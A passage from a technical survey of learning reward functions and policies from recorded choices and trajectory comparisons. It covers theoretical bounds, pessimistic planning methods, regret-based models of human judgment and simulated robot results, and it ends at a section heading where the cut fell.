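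A second theorem compares the copy with a policy trained to maximise r̂. The copy's expected return is at most order H²ε below the writers', while the trained policy's is at most order Hε below it. Li, Xu and colleagues describe this result as the first theoretical proof that reinforcement learning is effective for language models.

That claim is too strong, because a smaller upper bound does not show that the trained policy is better. The error ε also covers every possible string, including strings nobody has written, so fitting the recorded text well does not ensure that ε is small.

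The comparison also depends on leaving out entropy. The theorem assumes that writers maximise reward plus entropy. If entropy is counted, the copy's shortfall is the expected sum, over the steps, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its choices from the writers' choices. This sum is at most Hε, so the copy's bound is also linear in the horizon. A policy that maximises r̂ alone always gives the most probable response to a prompt. Whether that is better than writing as varied as people's depends, as with the manager, on whether the variation is error.

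In what Li, Xu and colleagues call initial experiments, they test whether r̂ scores the better of two responses higher. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, r̂ from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 70.2 percent of the time. The best of four reward models trained on preference data scored 70.1 percent, and the best of three other training-free methods scored 64.6 percent. The new method did much better than the trained models on chat (84.7 percent against at most 71.2), but worse than the best of them on mathematics, code and safety. On the hardest pairs, it scored 49.4 percent, about the same as guessing.

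On a second benchmark with more varied preferences, it averaged 59.3 percent, compared with 56.9 percent for the best alternative. Instructions also changed what it rewarded. When told to judge by the standards of a field such as business or entertainment, it did best on comparisons from that field.

The reward in these tests differs slightly from the one in the theorems. Li, Xu and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, in most tests multiplying the weight by 0.95 at each token, so the first 50 tokens carry about 92 percent of the weight in a long response. With unequal weights, the state values no longer cancel, so adding a constant to all the scores in one state would change the reward even though it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. On RM-Bench they multiplied the weight by 0.93 at each token, with a minimum of 0.03, and a lead of 0.1 points could easily depend on such settings.

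Li, Xu and colleagues also used the reward to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with the largest gain on Minerva (12.1 to 22.8) and the smallest on the AIME 2024 competition problems (19.0 to 20.4). They report no run with a different reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from this reward. In their sample answer, the original model started writing Python code and failed to solve the problem, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. Some of the improvement may therefore come from staying on task.

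In theory, further rounds would not help, because the trained policy is already the best one for its own reward. Li, Xu and colleagues also warn that training could amplify biases in the original model, since that model may reward false or harmful statements that fit the patterns it has learned.

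## What can be guaranteed when people compare whole trajectories?

Instead of recording what a manager did, we can show a judge two complete maintenance histories and ask which one went better. If the judge's answer depends on the two total rewards, we no longer need the person's discount factor or the reward of a reference action. The usual model is the Bradley–Terry model with returns in place of rewards:

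P(τ₁ preferred to τ₀) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀)))),

where r(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ. In the two-period machine example, replacing a worn machine and then keeping it returns 1.2, and keeping it twice returns 0. The judge prefers the first plan 77 percent of the time. Adding the same constant to every return changes none of these probabilities.

### Why the most likely reward can mislead

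Suppose judges compared plan A with plan B 1,000 times and preferred A 600 times. They compared plan C with plan A only twice and preferred C both times. Maximum likelihood estimation scores A 0.41 above B. It scores C as far above A as the model class allows, because two wins out of two are most likely if C always wins. A planner who trusts these scores picks C, although C may have won both comparisons by chance.

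Zhu and colleagues show that planning with the maximum-likelihood reward can fail in this way, and that a pessimistic version avoids the failure if the record covers the target policy. In their model, the return is θ·φ(τ), where φ lists d known features. They keep every θ in an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂ and score each policy by the worst of them, which gives

θ̂·v − β √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v), with v = E_π[φ(τ)] − E_ref[φ(τ)].

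Here Σ is the average, over the recorded pairs, of the outer product of each feature difference with itself, and β shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The penalty has the same form as Jin and colleagues', but it applies to the difference between the policy and a fixed reference, such as the policy that produced the recorded trajectories. If we used the worst plausible return by itself, the unknown level of the rewards would add uncertainty unrelated to the policy.

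### Planning against the worst plausible reward

Zhan and colleagues extend this idea to any class of reward functions, including neural networks, with returns between 0 and R. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, has three steps:

1. Find the reward r̂ that makes the recorded comparisons most likely.
2. Keep every reward in the class whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the log-likelihood of r̂.
3. For each policy, find the kept reward that minimises its expected return minus the reference's. Choose the policy for which this minimum is highest.

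With ζ = 3 and plan B as the reference, plan A scores 0.25, because a smaller lead would fit the 1,000 comparisons poorly. Plan C scores about −0.85, because two wins are still fairly plausible for a plan that loses most comparisons with A. B scores 0, so the planner picks A.

The theorem sets ζ to a constant times log(N/δ), where N is the bracketing number of the model class, a close relative of the covering number. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy then falls short of a target policy by at most

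constant × Cκ √(log(N/δ) / n).

The number κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the preference curve between −R and R, and C is a coverage coefficient. To define C, take any reward r in the class and let Δ(τ₀, τ₁) be the amount by which r gets the difference between two returns wrong. Then

C = max over r of E[Δ, with τ₀ from the target and τ₁ from the reference] / √(E[Δ², over recorded pairs]),

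or 0 if this is negative. C is large if some reward fits the recorded pairs well but greatly undervalues the target.

The proof is short. Let v(π, r) be the expected return of policy π under reward r minus the reference's, and let r* be the true reward, π* the target and π̂ the learned policy. With high probability, the set of kept rewards contains r*, so

v(π*, r*) − v(π̂, r*) ≤ v(π*, r*) − min_r v(π̂, r) ≤ v(π*, r*) − min_r v(π*, r).

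The second step holds because π̂'s lowest value under any kept reward is at least as high as the target's. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the target's true value and its lowest value under any kept reward. This gap is limited because every kept reward predicts the recorded comparisons well. κ bounds the error in returns that can result from a given error in predicted probabilities, and C bounds how much larger the error can be on the target than on the recorded data.

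If the target is the reference, C is zero, and the learned policy is at least as good as the one that generated the reference trajectories, apart from a small error in estimating the reference's return. If the dynamics are unknown, Zhan and colleagues also keep a set of plausible dynamics and assume the worst combination of reward and dynamics. This adds to the bound a term of order HR/√n, multiplied by a coverage coefficient for the dynamics and the square root of a richness term.

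### A record can cover every step and miss the total

Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each state and action separately is not enough. A version of their construction has two months and two engine oils, X and Y. Half of the recorded trajectories use X then Y, and the other half use Y then X. Each oil appears in half of the record in each month, so every step is well covered.

| Trajectory | In the record? | Return if X earns 1 and Y earns 0 | Return if Y earns 1 and X earns 0 |
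|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Y, X | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| X, X | No | 2 | 0 |
| Y, Y | No | 0 | 2 |

Under both rewards, the judge has no preference between the recorded trajectories, so each label is a fair coin flip, however many we collect. Any policy's losses under the two rewards add up to 2, so at least one of the losses is 1 or more. If the log included the reward of each step, one trajectory would be enough to tell which oil is better.

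For any step coverage constant above 1, Zhan and colleagues construct problems in which every method's expected loss stays above a fixed positive number as n grows. They describe this as the first theoretical result showing that offline learning is harder from trajectory comparisons than from observed step rewards. They also prove a lower bound that depends on trajectory coverage, the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability in the record. If this ratio can be as large as C_tr, no method can guarantee a loss below the order of √((C_tr − 1)/n) for large n. The upper bound nearly matches this, because C² is at most C_tr when the reference is the recorded distribution.

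Trajectory coverage can be very poor even when step coverage is good. If a fair coin decides which oil is used each month for ten months, step coverage is 2, but only one trajectory in 1,024 uses X throughout. The paper states this kind of gap as C against C^H, but in the example in its proof, the target never appears in the record, so the ratio is infinite.

The coin-flip record is much more useful if the return is a sum of monthly rewards, because C² is then at most H/2, or 5 for ten months, instead of 1,024. We can estimate the worth of each oil from trajectories with different numbers of X months, then add the estimates to evaluate a combination that nobody recorded. The two-month example fails because the oils always appear in opposite months. For the same number of comparisons, a record that varies the steps independently is therefore more informative than one in which they always occur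 together.

### Why the planning problem is hard

If we knew the reward for each step, we could plan backwards from the end. FREEHAND has no single reward to plan with, because each policy has its own worst case. If the reward is a neural network, even finding the worst case for one policy means searching over networks while keeping the likelihood above a threshold. When the reward depends on the whole trajectory, the policy may also need a separate choice for every possible history. With two states, two actions and a fixed starting state, there are 262,144 possible histories before the tenth choice.

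Small problems with linear rewards are easier to solve with standard optimisation methods, because a policy's expected return is linear in how often it visits each state and action, and the set of plausible θ is convex. For larger problems, Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the likelihood threshold with a weighted penalty and alternately updating the policy and the reward by gradient steps, but their theorem does not cover this method.

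### Replacing the set of rewards with a penalty

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose a penalty for which they can prove a bound. (This is Hyungkyu Kang, not the Kang of GLADIUS and the lecture note.) Their method, APPO, is a game between a policy and an adversary that chooses the reward. Against policy π, the adversary minimises

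J(π; r) − J(μ; r) + λ E|(r(τ₀) − r(τ₁)) − (r̂(τ₀) − r̂(τ₁))|,

where J is the expected return, μ is the behaviour policy, and the last expectation is over recorded pairs. The policy tries to maximise J(π; r) − J(μ; r).

The theorem requires λ to be larger than the trajectory coverage constant C_tr. To lower the best policy's return by 1 relative to the record's, the adversary has to disagree with r̂ by an average of at least 1/C_tr over the recorded pairs. The penalty for that disagreement is at least λ/C_tr, which is more than 1, so the adversary cannot gain by undervaluing the best policy.

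APPO searches for an action-value function f instead of a reward. It calculates the reward that f implies as f(s, a) minus the expected value of f at the next step under the policy π. This lets it work from recorded trajectories and an estimated model of the dynamics. After each round, it multiplies the probability of every action by exp(ηf(s, a)) and rescales. The final policy is a mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

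The bound assumes that the reward and dynamics classes contain the true reward and dynamics, and that a third class contains the action values of every policy under every candidate reward. To come within ε of the best policy, APPO needs on the order of C_tr²κ²H/ε² comparisons, times a logarithmic richness term. It also needs up to the order of R⁴H⁵/ε⁴ unlabeled trajectories. With H = R = 10 and ε = 1, that is a billion trajectories, even with constants and logarithms set to 1. The 1/ε⁴ factor arises because APPO needs about 1/ε² rounds, and each round makes the class of possible policies richer.

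*Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang and Zhou (2026), avoids the value class by letting the adversary choose the dynamics as well. The method, MCP, solves

max over π, min over r and P of J(π; r, P) − E_ref[r(τ)] + λ₁E₁(r) + λ₂E₂(P).

E₁ is APPO's penalty for differing from r̂, and E₂ penalises dynamics that differ from the maximum-likelihood estimate on recorded transitions. Wang and Zhou assume only that the reward and dynamics classes contain the true reward and dynamics, and that returns are bounded. The required amounts of both kinds of data grow as 1/ε². If each state variable depends on only a few others, a modified version avoids data requirements that grow exponentially with the number of variables.

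Wang and Zhou say that the record need only cover the policy we want to match, but their bound contains another factor, M_P. It measures how much larger the errors in the dynamics are under the policies MCP tries as it runs than in the record. If one of those policies runs engines far beyond any recorded mileage, M_P can be huge, even if the target policy never does so. We can't calculate M_P in advance, because it depends on which policies MCP tries.

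Both theorems also assume that the adversary finds its best response in every round. Gradient methods can attempt this with neural networks, which is what the papers mean by "tractable". But the problem is not convex, so the search may stop at a worse solution.

### Fitting values without an adversary

Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, remove the game altogether. Their method, PVO, first estimates the reward r̂ and the dynamics by maximum likelihood. It then picks the action-value function f that minimises

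Σ [(r_f(τ₀) − r_f(τ₁)) − (r̂(τ₀) − r̂(τ₁))]²,

where the implied reward r_f(s, a) is f(s, a) minus the expected value of the best action in the next state. The learned policy takes the action with the highest f.

The usual squared Bellman error compares f with r̂ at every step, but comparisons make r̂ accurate only for differences between trajectories' total rewards. PVO's loss uses those differences instead. PVO requires one fit rather than many rounds, and the numbers of comparisons and unlabelled trajectories it needs both grow as 1/ε².

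In exchange, PVO needs much better coverage. Its coverage constant takes the worst case over every policy the value class could produce, so the record has to cover bad policies as well as good ones. With plans A, B and C, PVO would follow the maximum-likelihood reward and pick C. The theorem still holds in this case only because such a record has a very large coverage constant.

The version in the experiments is more conservative than the theorem's. It trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values, so the policy is unlikely to choose actions that nobody took. It also uses the recorded next state instead of an average over possible next states, which brings back the double-sampling bias. The bias probably does little harm in a simulator whose movements are nearly deterministic.

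### Dropping the logistic curve

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* extends its method for recorded actions to comparisons. Each comparison becomes a linear inequality requiring the preferred trajectory to have the higher return. A linear program can find a reward that satisfies these inequalities. κ does not appear because there is no preference curve to invert.

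An inequality records which trajectory won but not by how much, and planning often requires both. Suppose trajectory A beats B 55 percent of the time and B beats C 88 percent of the time. Under the logistic model, A is worth about 0.2 more than B, and B is worth about 2 more than C, so B is better than an even chance of A or C. We couldn't tell this from the order alone, so a reward that predicts most winners correctly can still rank risky policies badly. Noisy judges also produce contradictory inequalities, so the program has to allow some violations.

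The table compares the methods that use a preference curve. It leaves out coverage, horizon and richness factors.

| Method | What the record must cover | Comparisons | Data on the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND | Target policy | κ²/ε² | 1/ε² |
| APPO | Best policy | κ²/ε² | up to 1/ε⁴ |
| MCP | Target policy and the policies tried on the way | κ²/ε² | 1/ε² |
| PVO | Every policy the value class can produce | κ²/ε² | 1/ε² |

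Halving ε takes four times as many comparisons with any of them. With APPO, it can take 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories.

### Results on simulated robot tasks

All three tractable methods that use a preference curve have results on the same eight Meta-World tasks, in which a simulated robot arm opens a drawer, turns a dial and so on. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts after learning from 1,000 comparisons between 25-step segments of recorded movement. The figures for APPO and the plain reward model come from Kang and Oh, and those for MCP from Wang and Zhou. The plain reward model method applies IQL, a standard offline method, to the maximum-likelihood reward. The first column shows IQL's results with the true reward.

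| Task | True reward | Plain reward model | APPO | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 88.3 | 8.5 | 59.0 | 62.9 |
| Button press, with wall | 56.3 | 0.5 | 63.0 | 69.7 |
| Box close | 93.4 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 10.5 |
| Dial turn | 75.4 | 69.4 | 81.4 | 48.4 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 87.5 | 17.4 | 20.8 |
| Sweep into | 78.8 | 26.0 | 18.2 | 34.1 |
| Drawer open | 100.0 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Lever pull | 98.5 | 89.0 | 77.0 | 83.3 |
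| Mean | 86.1 | 50.8 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| Mean with 500 comparisons | 86.1 | 49.2 | 53.9 | 48.7 |

APPO has a higher mean success rate than MCP with both 500 and 1,000 comparisons, although Wang and Zhou write that MCP has the best mean performance. MCP does have the best average rank, 2.25 against 2.81 for APPO. The button-press scores have standard deviations of nearly 20 points over a few training runs, so small differences mean little. The plain reward model easily beats both methods on the sweep task but fails almost completely on the two button tasks. A proven bound is therefore a poor predictor of which method will do best on a given task.

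Kang and Oh report that in their main results PVO outperforms APPO, IQL and three other methods on average, and that APPO's training is unstable and its results vary widely. When they put PVO's loss into two other offline algorithms, both improved substantially on these tasks with 1,000 comparisons. This suggests that much of PVO's advantage comes from fitting differences between totals.

None of these results tests the logistic model. According to Kang and Oh, a program generated the labels from the true reward, although Wang and Zhou describe them as real human feedback. The program labels the segment with the higher total as preferred if the totals differ by more than 12.5, and records a tie otherwise. The labels therefore contain none of the random errors that the theorems assume, and how often a segment wins gives almost no information about how much higher its total is.

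### The cost of a flat preference curve

As with recorded choices, large gaps take a lot of data to measure because the curve is nearly flat there. The number of comparisons needed includes a factor of κ², where κ is about exp(R).

| Largest difference in return | κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 490 million |

If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R = H and κ² grows like e^(2H). The amount of data DCPPO needs to learn from recorded actions contains the same exponential factor, along with |A|². Comparing whole trajectories therefore does not remove the exponential dependence on the horizon.

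Zhu and colleagues' bound contains exp(4BR_φ), where B limits the length of θ and R_φ the length of the features. Zhan and colleagues' bound contains exp(2R), but much of the difference comes from how they measure the range. If returns run from −BR_φ to BR_φ, two of them can differ by 2BR_φ, and setting R to that difference makes the second factor exp(4BR_φ) as well. The PVO paper also allows returns from −R to R but defines κ using differences only up to R. Including every possible difference, up to 2R, would raise its factor from about exp(2R) to exp(4R).

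The Hellinger-distance argument that would tighten DCPPO's bound should also work here without any new data, though none of these papers proves this. It would replace κ² with a constant times κ. When R = 5, κ² is about 23,000 and κ is about 150.

Another way to save data is to compare trajectories that are closer in value. Estimating a gap of 10 from n direct comparisons gives a variance of about 22,000/n. If we place four trajectories in between, each 2 apart, and divide the n comparisons equally among the five neighbouring pairs, the variance of the total gap falls to about 240/n, so we need roughly 90 times fewer comparisons for the same precision. If the record already contains such chains, maximum likelihood uses them automatically; otherwise, someone has to collect new comparisons.

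More interaction with the environment does not necessarily help. Kang and Oh also analyse a version of APPO that can run its policies in the real environment, but κ² remains in the bound because the new trajectories have no labels. Zhan and colleagues report the same kind of factor in earlier online methods that do collect new labels. They avoid explicit exponential growth with H by having judges compare single actions, whose values may differ much less than whole returns. If the record contains only trajectory comparisons, this approach requires new labels.

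### Comparisons and recorded actions reveal different things

In the oil example, about twenty recorded choices would usually be enough to tell which oil is better, while no number of comparisons between X-then-Y and Y-then-X would be. If oil X earns 1 and Y earns 0, a person who follows the softmax rule has a 73 percent chance of picking X each month. If the rewards are swapped, the chance is only 27 percent.

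The reverse happens with the shaped rewards for the two-period machine. A manager with a discount factor of 0.5 makes the same choices under the original and the shaped rewards, but the totals differ. Under the original rewards, replacing the worn machine and then keeping it returns 1 more than keeping it and then replacing it, so a judge prefers the first sequence 73 percent of the time. Under the shaped rewards, the first sequence returns 0.5 less, and the judge prefers it only 38 percent of the time. A few dozen comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones.

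If we know the total worth of every trajectory up to a constant, we can rank all policies, even under new dynamics, because a policy's expected return is an average of those totals. With recorded actions, we first have to separate present rewards from the person's expectations about the future. But a comparison provides at most one bit of information, while a trajectory of ten binary choices can provide up to ten. People who choose well also tend to leave records that cover good policies, whereas judges can only compare the trajectories we show them.

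## What if people judge a trajectory by how well it was chosen?

The bounds for trajectory comparisons assume that people add up the rewards and prefer the higher total. They might instead judge how good the decisions were. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret, which is how much return each action lost compared with the best available action. They applied this to segments, which are parts of a trajectory that may start or stop partway through.

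If every action leads to a definite next state, the regret of a segment is

regret = V*(first state) − [sum of rewards + V*(last state)],

where V*(s) is the return from state s onwards under the best policy. The judge prefers segment 1 to segment 2 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂)).

Suppose we run the machine for three periods, starting fresh, and show a judge only the first two. The best return over all three is 2.2.

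| First two periods | Rewards so far | State afterwards | Best reward in period 3 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, then replace | 1.2 | Fresh | 1 | 0 |
| Replace, then keep | 1.2 | Worn | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Someone who judges by total reward has no preference between these segments, but someone who judges by regret prefers the first 69 percent of the time, because the manager in the other segment replaced a machine that was still fresh. Knox and colleagues compare a car that is speeding towards a wall but has not yet lost any reward with a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The total-reward model ranks the car that is about to crash higher.

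For complete trajectories with the same starting state and no randomness, the two models agree, since nothing follows the last state.

### Bad decisions and bad luck

With random dynamics, the regret given by the formula above depends on luck as well as on decisions. For example, with the supplier whose parts leave a replaced machine worn half the time, replacing a worn machine with two periods to go is worth 0.8 and keeping it is worth 0.2. The formula gives the replacement a regret of −0.4 if the machine comes out fresh and 0.4 if it comes out worn, although replacing it was the right decision in both cases.

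Knox and colleagues therefore use the expected worth of each action instead of what happened after it:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

The advantage of an action is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a trajectory is minus the sum of its actions' advantages. Replacing the machine now has zero regret however the machine turns out, and keeping it has a regret of 0.6.

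This version assumes that people prefer a sound decision to a lucky one, so they would still call a winning lottery ticket a bad purchase. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by the decision or by the outcome, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

### What unlimited comparisons reveal

Suppose a judge compares segments by regret, and the record contains every possible pair of segments of some length, each compared infinitely often. Knox and colleagues prove that any reward that fits the judge's answers then has the same best policies as the true reward. Regret is zero for segments made up only of best actions and positive for all others, so the segments with zero regret rank highest. Together they contain every best action in every state. The proof holds even if the judge never makes random errors and we don't know the judge's discount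 factor.

Comparisons of totals can fail this test. Consider a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10, but a person who compares totals without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, so these rankings don't show which action is better. Comparisons of totals also fail when a task can end early and the compared segments have equal lengths. Adding 2 to every reward changes none of the answers, but it can change the reward per step from -1 to 1, which makes the best policy avoid finishing. Neither problem arises under the earlier bounds, which assume a fixed horizon and random errors.

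The regret result guarantees recovery of the best policy but not of the reward. Potential shaping adds the same Φ(s) to V*(s) and Q*(s, a), so it leaves every regret unchanged. Regret comparisons therefore leave the same ambiguity in the reward as recorded choices do. For planning with new dynamics or a different discount factor, it is more useful to ask people to compare total rewards.

### Which model describes people better?

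Knox and colleagues tested both models on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants steered a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts, practised driving, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Excluding people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

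They measured fit by the average negative log-probability that a model gave to answers it had not seen, so lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, the total-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 percent for the answer the person gave. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people also tended to favour the segment that improved the van's position more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3).

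The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one, though the regret model's policy usually had a slightly higher return. The van's moves had no random outcomes, so the experiment can't show whether people excuse bad outcomes caused by chance.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three ways to change how people judge trajectories: showing them the quantities that the chosen model uses, training them to follow the model, and rewording the question. Showing the quantities is only a proof of concept, because it requires already knowing the reward. Rewording also brought answers closer to the chosen model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some combinations of model and setting. An analyst therefore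 has some influence over which model fits people's judgments, but can't assume that a well-worded question is enough.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most methods for learning from comparisons assume that people judge trajectories by total reward. If people judge by regret instead, these methods can still fit the answers, but they learn an advantage for each state and action rather than a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows this by writing both models of judgment as a sum of per-step scores, where each score is either a reward or an advantage. The paper also examines whether this explains why the total-reward assumption works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

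With an accurate advantage, the mistake is harmless as long as conditions stay the same. By the Bellman equation,

A*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) − V*(s),

which is potential shaping of the reward with Φ = −V*. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, prove the corresponding result for the maximum-entropy model. Planning also becomes easier, because the best action in every state now earns zero and everything else earns less, so there is no need to look ahead.

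Mistaking an advantage for a reward matters when the dynamics change. In the earlier example with better servicing and poor parts, the best first action with a worn machine was to keep it. An advantage learned under the old dynamics still assigns −1 to keeping it, so a planner who treated that advantage as a reward would replace the machine.

The opposite mistake can lead to bad choices even under the same dynamics. Suppose judges compare single steps by immediate reward, and we read their answers as advantages. An action that loses 5 now and gains 8 later would seem 5 worse than doing nothing, so we would avoid it.

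### Learning the policy without a reward

If people judge regret, we can also skip the reward and learn the policy directly. Hejna and colleagues use the maximum-entropy model, in which the softmax rule gives

Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = α log π*(a | s),

where α is the weight on entropy and V* is now the log-sum value. The left-hand side is the advantage, so minus the regret of a segment is α times the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions. The judge prefers segment 1 to segment 2 with probability

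1 / (1 + exp(−α [Σ₁ γᵗ log π*(a | s) − Σ₂ γᵗ log π*(a | s)])),

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ run over the steps of each segment. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) picks the policy that makes the recorded answers most likely under this formula. It is close to an ordinary classification problem and needs no reward model, value function or model of the dynamics. For complete plans on the two-period machine with α = γ = 1, differences in log-probability equal differences in return, so this judge gives the same answers as a judge of totals.

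The substitution slightly changes what regret means. In a state with two equally good actions, the softmax policy takes each half the time, so either one scores log 0.5 = −0.69. A segment through ten such states scores 6.9 lower than a segment through ten states with a single obvious choice, although neither contains a mistake. Under Knox and colleagues' definition, both have zero regret.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the expert's optimal policy from unlimited comparisons. The proof assumes that the answers follow the regret model, that the policy class can represent the right policy, and that the comparisons cover all possible segments. The method also needs the judge's discount factor. The recovered policy is optimal for reward plus an entropy bonus, so it is a softmax policy rather than the best policy without noise.

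The theorem gives no error rate for a finite record and no coverage constant. Hejna and colleagues show why both matter, using an example with one state and three actions. If judges compare only the first two actions and split evenly, the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both fit the record perfectly, yet the second usually takes the third action, which nobody has judged. The further result that CPL's policy is always optimal for some reward does not help, because any policy π is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense for the reward log π(a | s).

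To fix this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's log-probabilities by a number λ between 0 and 1. Raising the probability of both segments now improves the fit, so the method selects (0.5, 0.5, 0). They prove that this breaks ties in favour of recorded actions. This resembles pessimism, but it comes without a bound on the policy's loss.

When the record had one comparison for every two segments, CPL beat P-IQL, a method that learns a reward first, on five of six simulated robot tasks. A program generated the labels from estimated regret, so the data matched CPL's assumption. With a few hundred human preferences or fewer, the results varied. CPL scored 109 to P-IQL's 89 on one hopping-robot record, but 48 to P-IQL's 72 on one walking-robot record. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walker labels don't follow the regret model, because one person produced them with a fixed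 set of rules.

### Taking account of who produced the trajectory

CPL scores each action as if the best policy were followed afterwards. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) argues that the score should instead reflect the policy π that produced the segment. It defines regret at each step as V*(s) − Q^π(s, a), where Q^π is the value of taking the action and then continuing with π.

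Their main theorem shows how the two scores differ:

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) = α E[Σ_{l>0} γˡ KL(π(· | s_l) ‖ π*(· | s_l))],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the expectation follows π after the action. This extends a result from the derivation of the softmax rule, where choosing with probabilities other than π* in one state cost exactly the divergence between them.

Suppose one recorded policy replaces a worn machine in the first period and would replace the fresh machine in the second. The first replacement's CPL score is log 0.684 = −0.38. Cho and colleagues' score subtracts the second period's divergence, log(1/0.310) = 1.17, which gives −1.55. Another policy keeps the worn machine and then follows π*, for a score of −1.15 under both methods. A judge who knows what each policy will do next prefers the second policy's segment 60 percent of the time. Under CPL, these answers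 would count as evidence that keeping a worn machine is the better action. Cho and colleagues call this problem likelihood mismatch.

Policy-labeled preference learning (PPL) adds the divergence term to CPL's objective. In practice, it estimates the term from the next few steps of the recorded segment. If the data don't identify which policy produced a segment, PPL assumes a policy that always takes the recorded actions.

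The table gives success rates averaged over six simulated robot tasks, calculated from Cho and colleagues' results. The mixed records come from policies of different quality. Dense records include comparisons between all pairs of segments, while sparse ones use each segment in only one comparison. Copying means training only on the preferred segments.

| Record | Copying | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
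| One quality, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| One quality, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

PPL has the highest average on every record, but it comes first in only 14 of the 24 individual comparisons, so the paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms" the others is too strong. CPL does worse than copying here, unlike in Hejna and colleagues' experiments. Cho and colleagues note that their labels may be noisier because they skipped a step that improves the regret estimates. Guessing the policy labels lowered performance only slightly when the recorded policies were of similar quality, but much more on mixed records, where the labels matter most. A program again generated the preferences, so these experiments don't show that people consider what a policy would do after the segment ends.

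### Comparing two actions in one state

When a judge compares two single actions in the same state, V*(s) is the same for both and cancels. If nothing follows the action, regret and total reward then predict the same choices. This is the usual setting for language models, where people compare complete replies to one prompt, so those comparisons can't show whether people judge by regret or by total reward. Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train language models on such comparisons, is the one-step case of CPL with probabilities measured relative to a reference model.

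The models differ again if people judge parts of a reply. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts PPL to this case, replacing log π* with log(π*/π_ref), where π_ref is the reference model. Adding a token to a text has no random outcome, so luck cannot be confused with skill. The paper argues that regret is still useful because it gives a natural meaning to preferences between intermediate steps of reasoning.

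For multi-step problems, Zhan and colleagues prove a bound for a judge who compares actions by their values Q*(s, a) under the best policy. Their method estimates the advantages at each step by maximum likelihood, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The amount of data needed contains the factor κ_A², which is defined like κ² for whole trajectories but with the range of advantages in place of the range of total returns.

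In the machine example, if the machine starts worn, returns over ten periods range from 0 to 6, so κ² is about 160,000. Over 100 periods, they range from 0 to 60, and κ² is about 10⁵². But one bad decision never lowers the return by more than 1, because the manager can replace the machine later. So κ_A² stays at about 26 however long the process runs. If a single action could ruin the machine for good, the advantage could be as large as all the remaining reward, and κ_A² would grow exponentially with the number of periods, as κ² does.

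The bound also depends on how often the best action is only slightly better than another. Zhan and colleagues assume that, along the best policy's path, the gap between the two is nonzero but smaller than x with probability at most (x/α₀)^β, for some α₀ and β. The loss then shrinks like n^(−β/(β+2)), where n is the number of comparisons at each step. For β = 1 this is n^(−1/3), slower than the usual 1/√n. If every nonzero gap exceeds some minimum, as in the machine example, the rate improves to 1/n.

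The method does not use pessimism, so the record has to cover more than the best policy's own actions. It must include comparisons between the best action and every alternative in each state the best policy visits, but it can leave out states that policy never reaches. The judge's task is also harder than comparing totals, because to answer correctly the judge must know how much the best policy would earn after each action.

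## What happens to the guarantees when people do not choose as the model says?

Every bound so far assumes that the model class contains the true choice rule. If people choose by some other rule, a longer record can make the learned policy worse. As the record grows, the estimates converge to the reward that fits best under the wrong rule, and the penalties shrink because they measure only sampling error.

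### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

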